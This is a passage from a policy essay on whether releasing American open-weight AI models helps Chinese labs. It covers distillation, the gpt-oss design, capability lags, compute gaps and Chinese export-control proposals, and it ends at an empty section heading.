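The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the phone and electronics company Xiaomi, gives an unusually full account of how a newer Chinese developer trains a large model. The model has 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active at a time. Xiaomi fine-tuned it on millions of examples whose answers came from the company's own specialised models. It then built about 120,000 programming tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 tasks with other tools for reinforcement learning. The report doesn't name the model that graded open-ended answers, so that model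 may have come from outside Xiaomi.

Xiaomi's method also shows that distillation can be useful beyond the start of training. The company trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used them to teach a single model by scoring that model's own attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, the model scored 67.8 before this stage, its best teacher 74.2, and the finished model 73.4. Across 12 tests, the finished model beat its best teacher on eight, but on seven of those by less than 2 points. With good training, then, a model taught by several specialists roughly matched the best of them on each test. This supports the parity argument's formula if it is applied to each capability separately. It also shows that a lab can produce varied teachers by itself.

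### Design ideas

A lab can learn from the design of a released model even if it never uses the model's answers. Most of what OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss's design was already public, as the table shows. The earlier examples come from OpenAI's own references and from Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, an analysis written in the week of the release.

| Feature | What OpenAI disclosed | What was already public |
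|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | About 4.25 bits per parameter for most of the network, which was in this format during post-training | The number format, MXFP4 |
| Attention windows | Every second layer looks only at the nearest 128 tokens | The same alternation in GPT-3 and, with a window of 4,096 tokens, in Google's Gemma 2 |
| Attention sinks | A learned number that lets part of the network ignore all earlier tokens | Several related methods |
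| Kernels | Fast low-level code for running the model on Nvidia chips | Some of the code, which OpenAI had released months before |
| Chat format | Markers that separate reasoning, tool use and final answers | The GPT-4o vocabulary, which the format extends |

Raschka found nothing novel in gpt-oss at first glance and considered the smaller model very similar to a Qwen3 model of comparable size. Where the two differed, gpt-oss sometimes went against the trend, using fewer and larger sub-networks than Qwen3. He guesses that leading developers' designs are similar partly because staff move between companies, and that most improvements come from data and training methods. OpenAI disclosed the least about those two areas.

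One feature did reach a Chinese model, and Xiaomi says so. When a language model processes a token, a mechanism called attention decides how much to draw on each earlier token. It gives each one a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so it has to spread its attention somewhere even if nothing earlier is relevant. An attention sink adds one more term to the denominator:

weight of token j = e^(score j) / (e^(sink) + sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

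Two earlier tokens that both score 0 would normally get a weight of 0.5 each. With a sink score of 2, each gets 1 / (7.4 + 2), or about 0.11, and the rest of the attention is not assigned to any token.

Xiaomi wanted most layers of its model to attend only to the nearest 128 tokens, which cuts the memory and computation for attention nearly sixfold on long texts. Short windows usually make a model worse, and in Xiaomi's test on a 32-billion-parameter model they lowered a general knowledge score from 57.3 to 54.9. Adding an attention sink that "follows the design used in gpt-oss" raised the score to 58.3, higher than without short windows. A reasoning score fell from 54.7 to 52.4 with short windows, then rose to 56.1 with the sink. Xiaomi adopted the sink for all its further experiments.

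Xiaomi got something useful from the American release that had nothing to do with the model's performance. MiMo-V2-Flash roughly matched Kimi K2 Thinking on most reasoning tests with about a third of the parameters, and the short windows made it cheaper to run. But OpenAI was not the only source of the idea. It credits earlier work, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes other learnable versions, including one from a study that had tested how adding them changes a model's attention. Xiaomi could have tried one of those. gpt-oss added a simple version with working code, and showed that a leading developer had relied on it in a large model. That might have saved Xiaomi some weeks of experiments, or it might only have determined which paper Xiaomi cited.

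Another Chinese company, MiniMax, tested the same idea, a sink in the style of gpt-oss, for a new attention design, according to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). It found no clear or consistent improvement and left the sink out because of the extra complexity.

### Borrowing in the other direction

American developers learn from Chinese releases in the same ways, and probably more often. Yan and colleagues list more than a dozen open projects that copied DeepSeek's method of training small models on R1's reasoning, including two by Nvidia. Nvidia trained one of its Nemotron models on 30 million examples based on R1-0528. *Learning to Reason* (2025), by Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues at Dicta and Nvidia, compares reasoning traces from the Chinese R1 and the American gpt-oss as training material. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI improved Tülu 3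 with small Qwen models.

OpenAI had kept the full reasoning of its o1 model hidden, which made the model harder to distil. DeepSeek's R1 showed its reasoning in full, and OpenAI followed suit seven months later with gpt-oss.

Scientists also use Chinese open models far more than gpt-oss. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models used in papers that rely on a single model family. Qwen appears in 22.0% of these papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9% and gpt-oss in 0.7%. Chinese families account for 60.5% of all open-weight use in them. Qwen came out about two years before gpt-oss, so the figures understate how popular gpt-oss might become. Still, they give little sign that researchers depend on it.

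Chinese labs can learn American methods without getting any weights. Xiaomi's method of scoring a student model's own attempts draws on work published by Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup that had also released code for it. A detailed paper or training code can be more useful to a lab than a model it has already matched. A company that wants to limit what it gives Chinese labs may have more reason to review its technical report than its weights.

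### How the forecast turned out

Mowshowitz predicted that Chinese companies would rush to distil gpt-oss, build on it and work out much of how OpenAI had trained it. Part of this happened. Alibaba Cloud distilled it, Meituan's researchers trained on half a million of its solutions and analysed its reasoning, and Xiaomi copied a piece of its design. The commenter who replied to Mowshowitz did not expect these uses by serious companies.

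These cases don't amount to a rush, though. The models that Alibaba Cloud and Meituan's researchers trained on gpt-oss's answers were small research models, and Xiaomi reports that its own models generated the fine-tuning answers for its large model. None of the three describes reconstructing OpenAI's training methods. The strongest evidence for the forecast is that several student models did better with gpt-oss as their teacher than with R1. The strongest evidence against it is that Qwen's own models were better teachers than gpt-oss for other students.

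The documented cases are also a minimum, and the gaps in the record favour the sceptics. A lab has to describe its model's design so that others can run it, but it doesn't have to reveal which models' answers it trained on, and it has some reason not to. A lab could have used gpt-oss to write a few million solutions for a flagship model without saying so.

The later steps in the forecast have less support. Chinese labs released many new models in the months after gpt-oss came out, but they had also done so in the months before. Their gap to closed American models did not clearly narrow. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Mowshowitz quoted an o3-Pro estimate that suggested gpt-oss would cut a year from the time capabilities take to spread. If it had, the gap should have changed much more by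 late 2026. On this evidence, it was wrong to call the release a "huge mistake" for its effect on China's leading labs. Mowshowitz was right that these labs can still learn something from a model they have matched, but developers like Xiaomi, which had fewer strong models of their own in 2025, probably gained the most.

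## Capabilities the rival has not matched

The conclusion that gpt-oss did little for leading Chinese labs depends on what those labs already had, so it doesn't extend to an American release that beats every Chinese model at something important, such as programming, hacking or AI research. In the earlier formula, W would then be above R and the gain would be positive.

People who defend the parity argument can accept this, since the argument assumes parity. It is a mistake to conclude from a finding about one release in August 2025 that American open weights in general don't help China.

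### What American companies have held back

In recent years, no leading American closed-model lab has released the weights of its best model. OpenAI at first withheld even GPT-2 in 2019, and released the open-weight gpt-oss two days before the much stronger GPT-5. Google releases Gemma's weights but keeps Gemini closed.

In October 2026, Meta similarly unveiled a closed model, Muse Wonder, a few days before it published Muse Spark Open, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Lambert puts Muse Wonder about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on traditional benchmarks. Muse Spark Open was behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It was probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already released version 1.3.

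Smaller developers sometimes publish their best models. Reflection, for example, published its first model, Beam. But Beam was behind the leading Chinese models, so it can't show what a release ahead of them would do.

The closest precedent is probably Llama 3.1, Meta's flagship model, which was only 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure when it came out in July 2024. Chinese labs had fewer strong models of their own then, so Llama 3.1 may well have given them something they lacked, though it is hard to tell how much time it saved them.

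The verdict on gpt-oss therefore can't be extended to a frontier release. Such a release is plausible. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver frontier open-weight models that meet set standards for performance and safety.

### How much time a frontier release could save

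If an American company publishes the weights of its best model on launch day, Chinese labs get a model they would probably have matched eventually, so the release saves them at most the time that would have taken. In AISI's hacking tests, leading open-weight models lagged leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. That range is a rough upper limit on the time saved, before subtracting the time labs need to adopt the model.

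Adoption takes time because the weights are only part of a working system. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an essay Nathan Lambert wrote in April 2026, lists two other parts: the tools a model uses to act, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the chips and software that run it. A Chinese lab would have to build or adapt these. If that takes two months, which is only an assumption, the release saves:

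4 − 2 = 2 months, or 7 − 2 = 5 months

A company could also publish a model some time after launching it. If L is the lag, x the model's age when the weights come out and a the adoption time, the formula becomes:

time gained = max(0, L − x − a)

If a rival is seven months behind and needs two months to adopt a published model, publishing a three-month-old model saves it two months, and publishing a five-month-old one saves it no time.

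Actual launch dates give similar results for general ability. On Raschka's figures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in early June 2026. The first Chinese open-weight model to pass it seems to have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published 148 days later. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, Chinese labs would have had that level almost five months sooner, or about three months sooner after allowing two months for adoption. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, and Kimi matched it 64 days later. With the same allowance, publishing its weights would have saved Chinese labs almost no time.

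The two results differ so much because Chinese flagships come out every few months. An American release just after one of them saves China more time than a release just before the next.

These estimates could be too high, because a lab may have a better model in development than the best one it has published. They could also be too low if the American model is an unusually large advance. On an April Interconnects podcast, Lambert said he did not expect an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos that year. By October, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 still trailed it by 5 points on Epoch AI's cyber index. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, the head start in hacking might have been longer than AISI's 7 months. Publishing a model that a company had used only internally could save a rival even more time, because the usual estimates count from public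 launch.

### Other capabilities, other lags

AISI warns against applying its cyber estimate to other capabilities, and in some fields Chinese models have had no lag. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 achieved state-of-the-art results in January 2026 at agentic search, in which a model browses the web by itself to answer a question. An American release at that time would have added little to China's capabilities in agentic search, however good the model was at mathematics.

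The table applies the same two months of adoption to several measurements.

| What the tests measured | Lag | Time saved after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic search, Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | None | None |
| General ability, Fable 5 and 5.1 against Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 to 5 months | 0 to 3 months |
| Hacking, AISI's tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 5 months |
| Five fields together, CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | About 6 months |

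The choice of benchmark can change such figures even within one field. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so models from different years shouldn't be compared on one fixed set. It adds that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it got in January 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Chinese labs may therefore have matched an American model on a benchmark well before they matched it at work people would pay for. In that case, an analyst who relied on the benchmark would put T(W) too early and underestimate how much publishing the American model would have helped those labs.

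How much a release helps also depends on the difficulty of the work. Mozilla judges that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A Chinese company that needs help with ordinary programming would therefore gain little from a frontier release, while one that wants a model to run a long project by itself might gain a lot.

### Training that a rival could not afford

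Anyone who downloads a model's weights benefits from the developer's training computation without owning the chips that performed it. For a country short of advanced chips, this could be the most valuable part of a frontier release.

Epoch AI's satellite study of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia gives an idea of China's compute shortage. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power supply from the cooling equipment on its roofs and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably contains. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much capacity.

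Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours. Horinger could in principle supply that in about a day:

2,100,000 / 81,000 ≈ 26 hours

A large Chinese company could have paid for nearly all the training that went into gpt-oss. That may not be true of a frontier model. If training one occupied all of Colossus 2 for 60 days, the same computation would take Horinger 840 days, or more than two years. The 60 days are hypothetical, since the leading labs don't usually publish such figures, but they show how much computation a download could replace.

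Horinger's capacity won't grow quickly enough to change this soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

Comparing two sites exaggerates the difference in one respect, because a Chinese developer isn't limited to Horinger. Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese data centres that probably match or slightly exceed it. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that foreign cloud services give them the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year. That is close to the capacity of Colossus 2, but many companies share the rented chips.

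The United States still leads China in computing power and AI spending. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Chinese models are months rather than years behind despite China's shortage of chips, partly because their developers use chips efficiently and partly because a lab can copy some of a stronger model's ability through distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch. A frontier release therefore saves a Chinese lab months, even if the lab's own chips would need two years to repeat the training, because the lab would otherwise have found a way to reach the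 same level with less computing. The release also saves the lab a large amount of computing, which it can use for other models.

That could change if the cheaper methods become harder to use. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. By the same calculation, a release would save Chinese labs seven months if they were nine months behind. The more the United States slows Chinese labs, the more time a single frontier release would save them.

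Chinese labs could also keep training a published model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what further training can achieve. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and improved it mainly through much more reinforcement learning. The company announced it only three months after K3. A lab that did the same with an American frontier model would pay only for the extra training, and could keep its advantage for longer.

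### The cost of running a very large model

Frontier models are expensive to run, which limits what a rival gets from the weights. In the April essay, Lambert guessed that Mythos might have about 8 trillion parameters and that running such a model would take on the order of 100 H100s and cost about $10,000 a day. Lambert asked readers not to treat these figures as ground truth. The parameter and chip counts are at least consistent with each other, since 8 trillion parameters at one byte each take up 8,000 gigabytes, the memory of 100 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

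For a leading Chinese lab, $10,000 a day is a small expense. Horinger alone has enough capacity for about 800 such installations, and one would be enough to study the model or start generating training data with it. A university group would have to pay more than $3.6 million a year. Such groups gained the most from gpt-oss because it runs on a single chip, but they might gain the least from a model like Mythos.

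Even a large company might struggle to offer the model to millions of customers. Moonshot could not meet demand for Kimi K3, which is about a third of the size Lambert guessed for Mythos. Price would also discourage routine use. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. A Chinese company would have reason to use its own model for most work and the American one only where its own fails.

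The running cost would limit the lab less if it used the large model to train a smaller one. With the weights, the lab would get the full reasoning and token probabilities that are often unavailable from closed models, and a model clearly better than the smaller one could improve it much more than gpt-oss could. The smaller model might lose some of the frontier model's ability and still be better than anything the lab could have trained by itself.

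### Ahead in general, behind in one field

An American open-weight model can exceed Chinese models at a particular skill without being at the overall frontier. In July 2026, Kimi K3 led open-weight models in general ability but was far behind the best American models on ExploitBench. An American open-weight model with middling general ability but strong performance on ExploitBench would have given Chinese labs a capability they had not matched.

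Kimi K3 scored 33% on a hacking test, apparently because it could not do better. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is weaker at hacking than it could have been because Moonshot chose to limit it. When the company introduced the model in October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reported growing worry about AI-powered cyberattacks at the time. Constantin reports that the removal cut the model's score on the same test from 90.5% to 81%.

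The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, only about a sixth of the 57.5 points the score would otherwise have gained from one model to the next. These figures are Moonshot's own, and outsiders couldn't check them when the company announced them because it hadn't yet published the weights.

If an American company now published a model that scored 85% on the same test, it would beat the published Kimi model by 4 points. But Moonshot must have based its 90.5% figure on something, presumably a version trained with the cyberattack material. If Moonshot kept that version, the American release would give it nothing. Otherwise, it could put the material back and train again, which would probably take weeks rather than months.

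Other Chinese labs can download only the weaker version of Kimi, so the American model might help them, unless they have something better of their own. They could also try to restore the missing skill by training Kimi on hacking problems, but it is hard to predict how well this would work. When OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking, its scores hardly changed, but nobody had deliberately removed part of that model's ability.

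A gap of this kind doesn't reliably show what the Chinese state lacks. A government agency could ask Moonshot for the stronger version and would have little need for an American substitute. Criminals can't do that, so if more Chinese labs hold back hacking ability while American developers publish it in full, American releases could become more useful to criminals without helping Moonshot.

### Does a lead of a few months matter?

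Two to five months sounds short. Some people think it could still be decisive, because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. A lab with a better model might do research faster, produce the next model sooner, and use that one to go faster still. Let d be the number of months for which the lab has the released model before it would have had an equally good one, and s how many times faster it does research with the released model than with its own. The extra progress, measured in months of ordinary research, is:

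extra progress = (s − 1) × d

If the lab works 10% faster for five months, it gains half a month. It gains two and a half months if it works 50% faster, and five if it works twice as fast. The formula leaves out compounding, which is too small to matter much at 10%. At twice the speed, however, the lab may reach its next model early enough to start the cycle again before the first advantage runs out.

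Many people in the industry take automated AI research seriously. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 people who work at frontier AI companies urged Washington in July 2026 to build up the means to "pace" such research by coordinating with other countries. Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies could establish a commanding lead over China, but that the chance to do so may not last. On this view, giving a rival even a few months at the wrong time could be a serious mistake, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

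The opposite view is that such a lead soon expires. If Anthropic had published Fable 5 in June, Chinese labs would have been level with the best public model for 84 days, until Fable 5.1 came out. By November they had a better model of their own. For many uses, getting the American model five months earlier would have made little lasting difference. An army that takes a year to approve new software might not have started using it before the better Chinese one came out.

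A shortage of chips also weakens the compounding argument. A lab that wants AI to speed up its research has to run many copies of the model, often for days at a time, on chips its researchers also need for experiments. If each copy takes 100 H100s, a Chinese lab short of chips would get less out of the same weights than the American company that trained them. The value of s therefore depends on both the lab's chips and the model, and the same release could speed up OpenAI's research much more than DeepSeek's.

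In ordinary commercial use, the advantage of an open release seems to expire once it is matched, because a company simply switches to the next model. That seems less likely for hacking, because an attacker who steals files or hides in a network during those five months can keep the files or the access after everyone else catches up. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Releasing a frontier model's weights on its launch day would leave defenders no such time.

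The compounding argument is harder to judge, because s is difficult to measure from outside a lab and will probably rise as models improve. A head start that would have faded in 2025 could matter much more in 2027, and by then nobody could withdraw the weights.

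## When the match depends on American models or on China staying open

In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was ahead of every American open-weight model in overall ability. That lead could matter less if American companies stopped Chinese labs from training on the answers of closed American models, which might slow the labs down. It could also matter less if Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights, because many Chinese firms would then lose the models that currently make an American release redundant.

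### What Chinese developers take from closed models

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for evidence of distillation. According to the Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Chinese companies have written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

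Chinese researchers have described using OpenAI's models to produce training data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, then used the plans to train a smaller model.

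A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on an American model's answers appeals to companies short of chips because the model has to answer a hard question only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes.

These are research projects, though, and they don't reveal how Moonshot or DeepSeek trains a flagship model.

### The accusations and the replies

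American accusations go much further. Writing on Anthropic's website in July 2026, Dario Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". The Next Web reported that on 8 September three US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of running such operations, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials had already warned Chinese regulators that some of this collecting could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official cited by Reuters. Distillation is indeed common and not illegal in itself, but the complaint is about taking answers from companies whose terms forbid this use. Anthropic doesn't let customers train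 competing systems on Claude's answers without permission, and OpenAI has a similar rule with some exceptions.

People also disagree about the Chinese state's role. Amodei describes the operations as backed by an authoritarian state that wants to overtake the United States. The government documents that Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation, partly to make AI cheap enough to use throughout Chinese manufacturing, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

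The parity argument depends most on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Neither description is a measurement, and everyone involved has a stake in the answer. The second seems more plausible to the extent that recent gains came from reinforcement learning, which depends little on a teacher model, but "one factor" could still be a large one.

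Amodei also claims that distillation can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal. If so, distillation could still be enough for them to match American open-weight models, because those trail the frontier too. Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models when Amazon released it. Closed American models may therefore be part of the reason open American models have so little left to offer China.

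### If Chinese labs lost access

Losing access to a release would matter most directly when it is ahead of what a Chinese lab has, because the lab would need longer to catch up.

Suppose that at its present pace the lab would need g months to match a release. Let f be the share of that pace it would lose without closed American models, and a the adoption time in months. Then:

time gained = max(0, g / (1 − f) − a)

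The table applies this to a release that is five months ahead, with two months for adoption. The values of f are invented. The 20% row is one reading of "one factor among several", and the 60% row is one reading of "the main reason".

| Share of its pace the lab loses | Months to match the release unaided | Months the release saves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 4.25 |
| 60% | 12.5 | 10.5 |

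Cutting off access would make the release only slightly more useful to the lab if the people close to Chinese developers are right, but the release could save the lab most of a year if the US official is right.

A matched release still saves nothing, whatever the value of f, but the match might not last. Suppose the best Chinese model leads the best American open-weight model by 6 points and both sides improve by 2 points a month. The Chinese labs then lose their access and slow to 1 point a month. American open-weight models draw level after six months. After nine months, a new American release would be 3 points ahead, and Chinese labs would need three months to catch up to it. So a company that found in January that its release gave China nothing couldn't assume the same of a new release in October.

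Blocking distillation therefore makes open releases more consequential. A Chinese lab that could no longer query Claude would have more reason to distill the best American open-weight model instead, and nobody could cut off its access to those weights. If the United States managed to enforce a crackdown on distillation while an American company published weights close to the frontier, the release would undo some of the crackdown's effect.

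The slowdown would probably be smaller than the share of progress that now comes from closed models, because Chinese labs would look for substitutes. They would keep the answers they had already collected, and they could distil each other's models. They could also pay scientists, doctors and lawyers to solve problems and write out their reasoning, as American labs already do at great expense. China has no shortage of such experts, but its labs presumably prefer to query a model because it is cheaper and faster.

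The one brief test of what happens when access ends came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities. According to Lawfare, it was the first time the United States had applied such controls to an AI model rather than to chips. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model any company could download and run without worrying about borders. But the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 9 July, when the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the episode in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

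A few weeks is far too short to find out how much Chinese labs depend on American models. GLM-5.2 must have been finished before the controls began, and labs could still use any answers they had saved.

### What the choice of teacher suggests

Chinese labs don't need anyone's permission to train on gpt-oss's answers. Collecting answers from Claude or GPT costs money, breaks the provider's terms and can get the lab's accounts closed. If labs do it on an industrial scale anyway, they must think they can learn something from the closed models that they can't learn from the free ones. This fits the claim that an American open-weight model offers Chinese labs little once Chinese open models match it.

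I wouldn't be surprised if that were most of the story, but the evidence is lopsided.

Anthropic and OpenAI can see who queries their closed models and have a reason to complain about it. If a lab ran gpt-oss in-house, nobody would notice or have grounds to object. The accusations would therefore concern closed models even if labs used open and closed models equally.

Developers also don't always pick the strongest teacher. The Meituan team used GPT-4o, perhaps out of habit or because its tools already worked with that model. By the time the team published its work in February 2026, GPT-4o was almost two years old and Chinese open-weight models had overtaken it. Alibaba Cloud likewise chose gpt-oss as a teacher even though Qwen models were available.

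Llama's decline is better evidence that Chinese labs no longer need American weights. Many of these labs built on Llama in 2023, but the disputes in 2026 are about the outputs of closed models.

### Beijing's hesitation about open weights

The parity argument also assumes that the Chinese actor can use the Chinese models. For most firms, this requires someone to publish the weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found in March that most Chinese labs still published their weights. By then, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. But Meinhardt and colleagues warned in 2025 that the Chinese government might not keep supporting open weights.

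Beijing sent mixed signals in July 2026. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. Just over a week earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* mentions an unofficial proposal from legal scholars and options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

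Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks the government hasn't made up its mind. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he points out that Xi's speech also called for security and control, and that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models. Beijing could stop a company from publishing weights whenever it wanted, so Webster infers that officials considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

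The Chinese government has good reasons to allow open releases. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring customers to Chinese cloud services, help startups attract investors and undercut American companies' high prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would outweigh these benefits, because the state already watches its internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. A cyber threat to China's own interests seems to Webster more likely to make the government restrict releases.

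### The draft export controls

A Chinese proposal from October fits Webster's guess about cyber threats fairly well. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, dated 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The state news agency Xinhua named two of them. China would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. A ministry spokesperson said that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems.

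The draft is lenient toward open weights in general. It does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A company that wanted to publish restricted AI technology would need a licence, but would get it automatically. Selling access through an API, a website or an app would not count as an export, while installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines generally would. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this distinction could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad.

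The ministry could later make the automatic licence harder to get. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly describes the proposal as a reminder that Beijing can stop the flow of models, even though it isn't doing so now. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* said the draft signalled a potential shift in China's longtime support for open weights.

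Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register since the day of the announcement, and public consultation ran until 15 November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the interim rules did not stop the release of a Chinese flagship model.

Hacking could be the first ability to disappear from Chinese releases. It is unclear whether the ministry would treat a general model that happens to be good at finding software flaws as restricted technology. A cautious lab might remove the ability rather than ask the ministry, and Moonshot had already removed cyberattack material from the training data for K3.1 Pro. If other labs did the same, Chinese open-weight models could keep their lead in programming and mathematics while American ones moved ahead in hacking.

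Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba had also kept its flagship closed in April, so this was not entirely new. If Helen Toner is right that Chinese labs publish weights partly because they are behind, a lab that catches up has less reason to publish them because it has more to sell.

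### Who would miss the open models

If Alibaba keeps its best model's weights private, it still has the model, so its baseline doesn't change. The Chinese state wouldn't lose much either, since it could ask a company for a private copy.

Other leading labs could no longer study each other's newest designs or train on the full reasoning of each other's models, so each would have to do more of the work itself. An American open-weight model might then be the best outside model available to them, though labs with strong models of their own would still have limited use for it.

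Smaller Chinese firms would lose the most. They could probably still rent access to Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's service, which would be enough for many jobs. But a hospital that won't send patient records to another company, or a startup that wants to retrain a model for its own product, needs the weights. Alibaba could license them privately to Chinese customers, but it couldn't publish them for Chinese users alone, because someone would soon copy the files abroad.

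These firms would keep every model they had already downloaded, so the loss wouldn't affect them at once. In early December 2026 the best American open-weight model was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese labs published nothing more and American developers kept up their pace, an American release would pass Kimi in roughly March 2027. From then on, each better American release would give small Chinese firms something they couldn't download from a Chinese lab, even if Alibaba and Moonshot had stronger unreleased models.

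An American ban on Chinese models would have no such effect, because Chinese labs and firms would have the same models as before. The ban would keep Chinese models from American companies, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how some of those companies build products on them. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban in July, after the release of Kimi K3.

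### Checking a match from outside

Closure would also make it harder for anyone outside China to tell whether Chinese models still match American ones. CAISI or AISI can run an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers, keep its test questions private and repeat the test a year later. If the model is available only through an API, the developer sees the questions, can change the model between tests and can refuse the tester an account. If China kept its most capable models for domestic use, foreign testers might get no access.

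More uncertainty about the rival's model gives the American company less reason to be confident that its release won't help China. In the earlier example of a release that seemed level with the rival, an uncertainty of 5 points either way meant an expected gain of 2.5 points for China. If testers lose access and the uncertainty widens to 10 points either way, the expected gain doubles to 5 points, even though the rival's model is no different.

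If Chinese labs stopped publishing their models, American models would rise to the top of public open-weight rankings, and each new one would appear to help China. That might be true for small Chinese firms, but not for a lab that had a better unpublished model. Amodei worries most about a model that a Chinese lab trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. Outsiders couldn't include that model in a comparison, so an American company could overestimate how much its own release would help the people who had the secret model.

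## Using the argument to decide what to release

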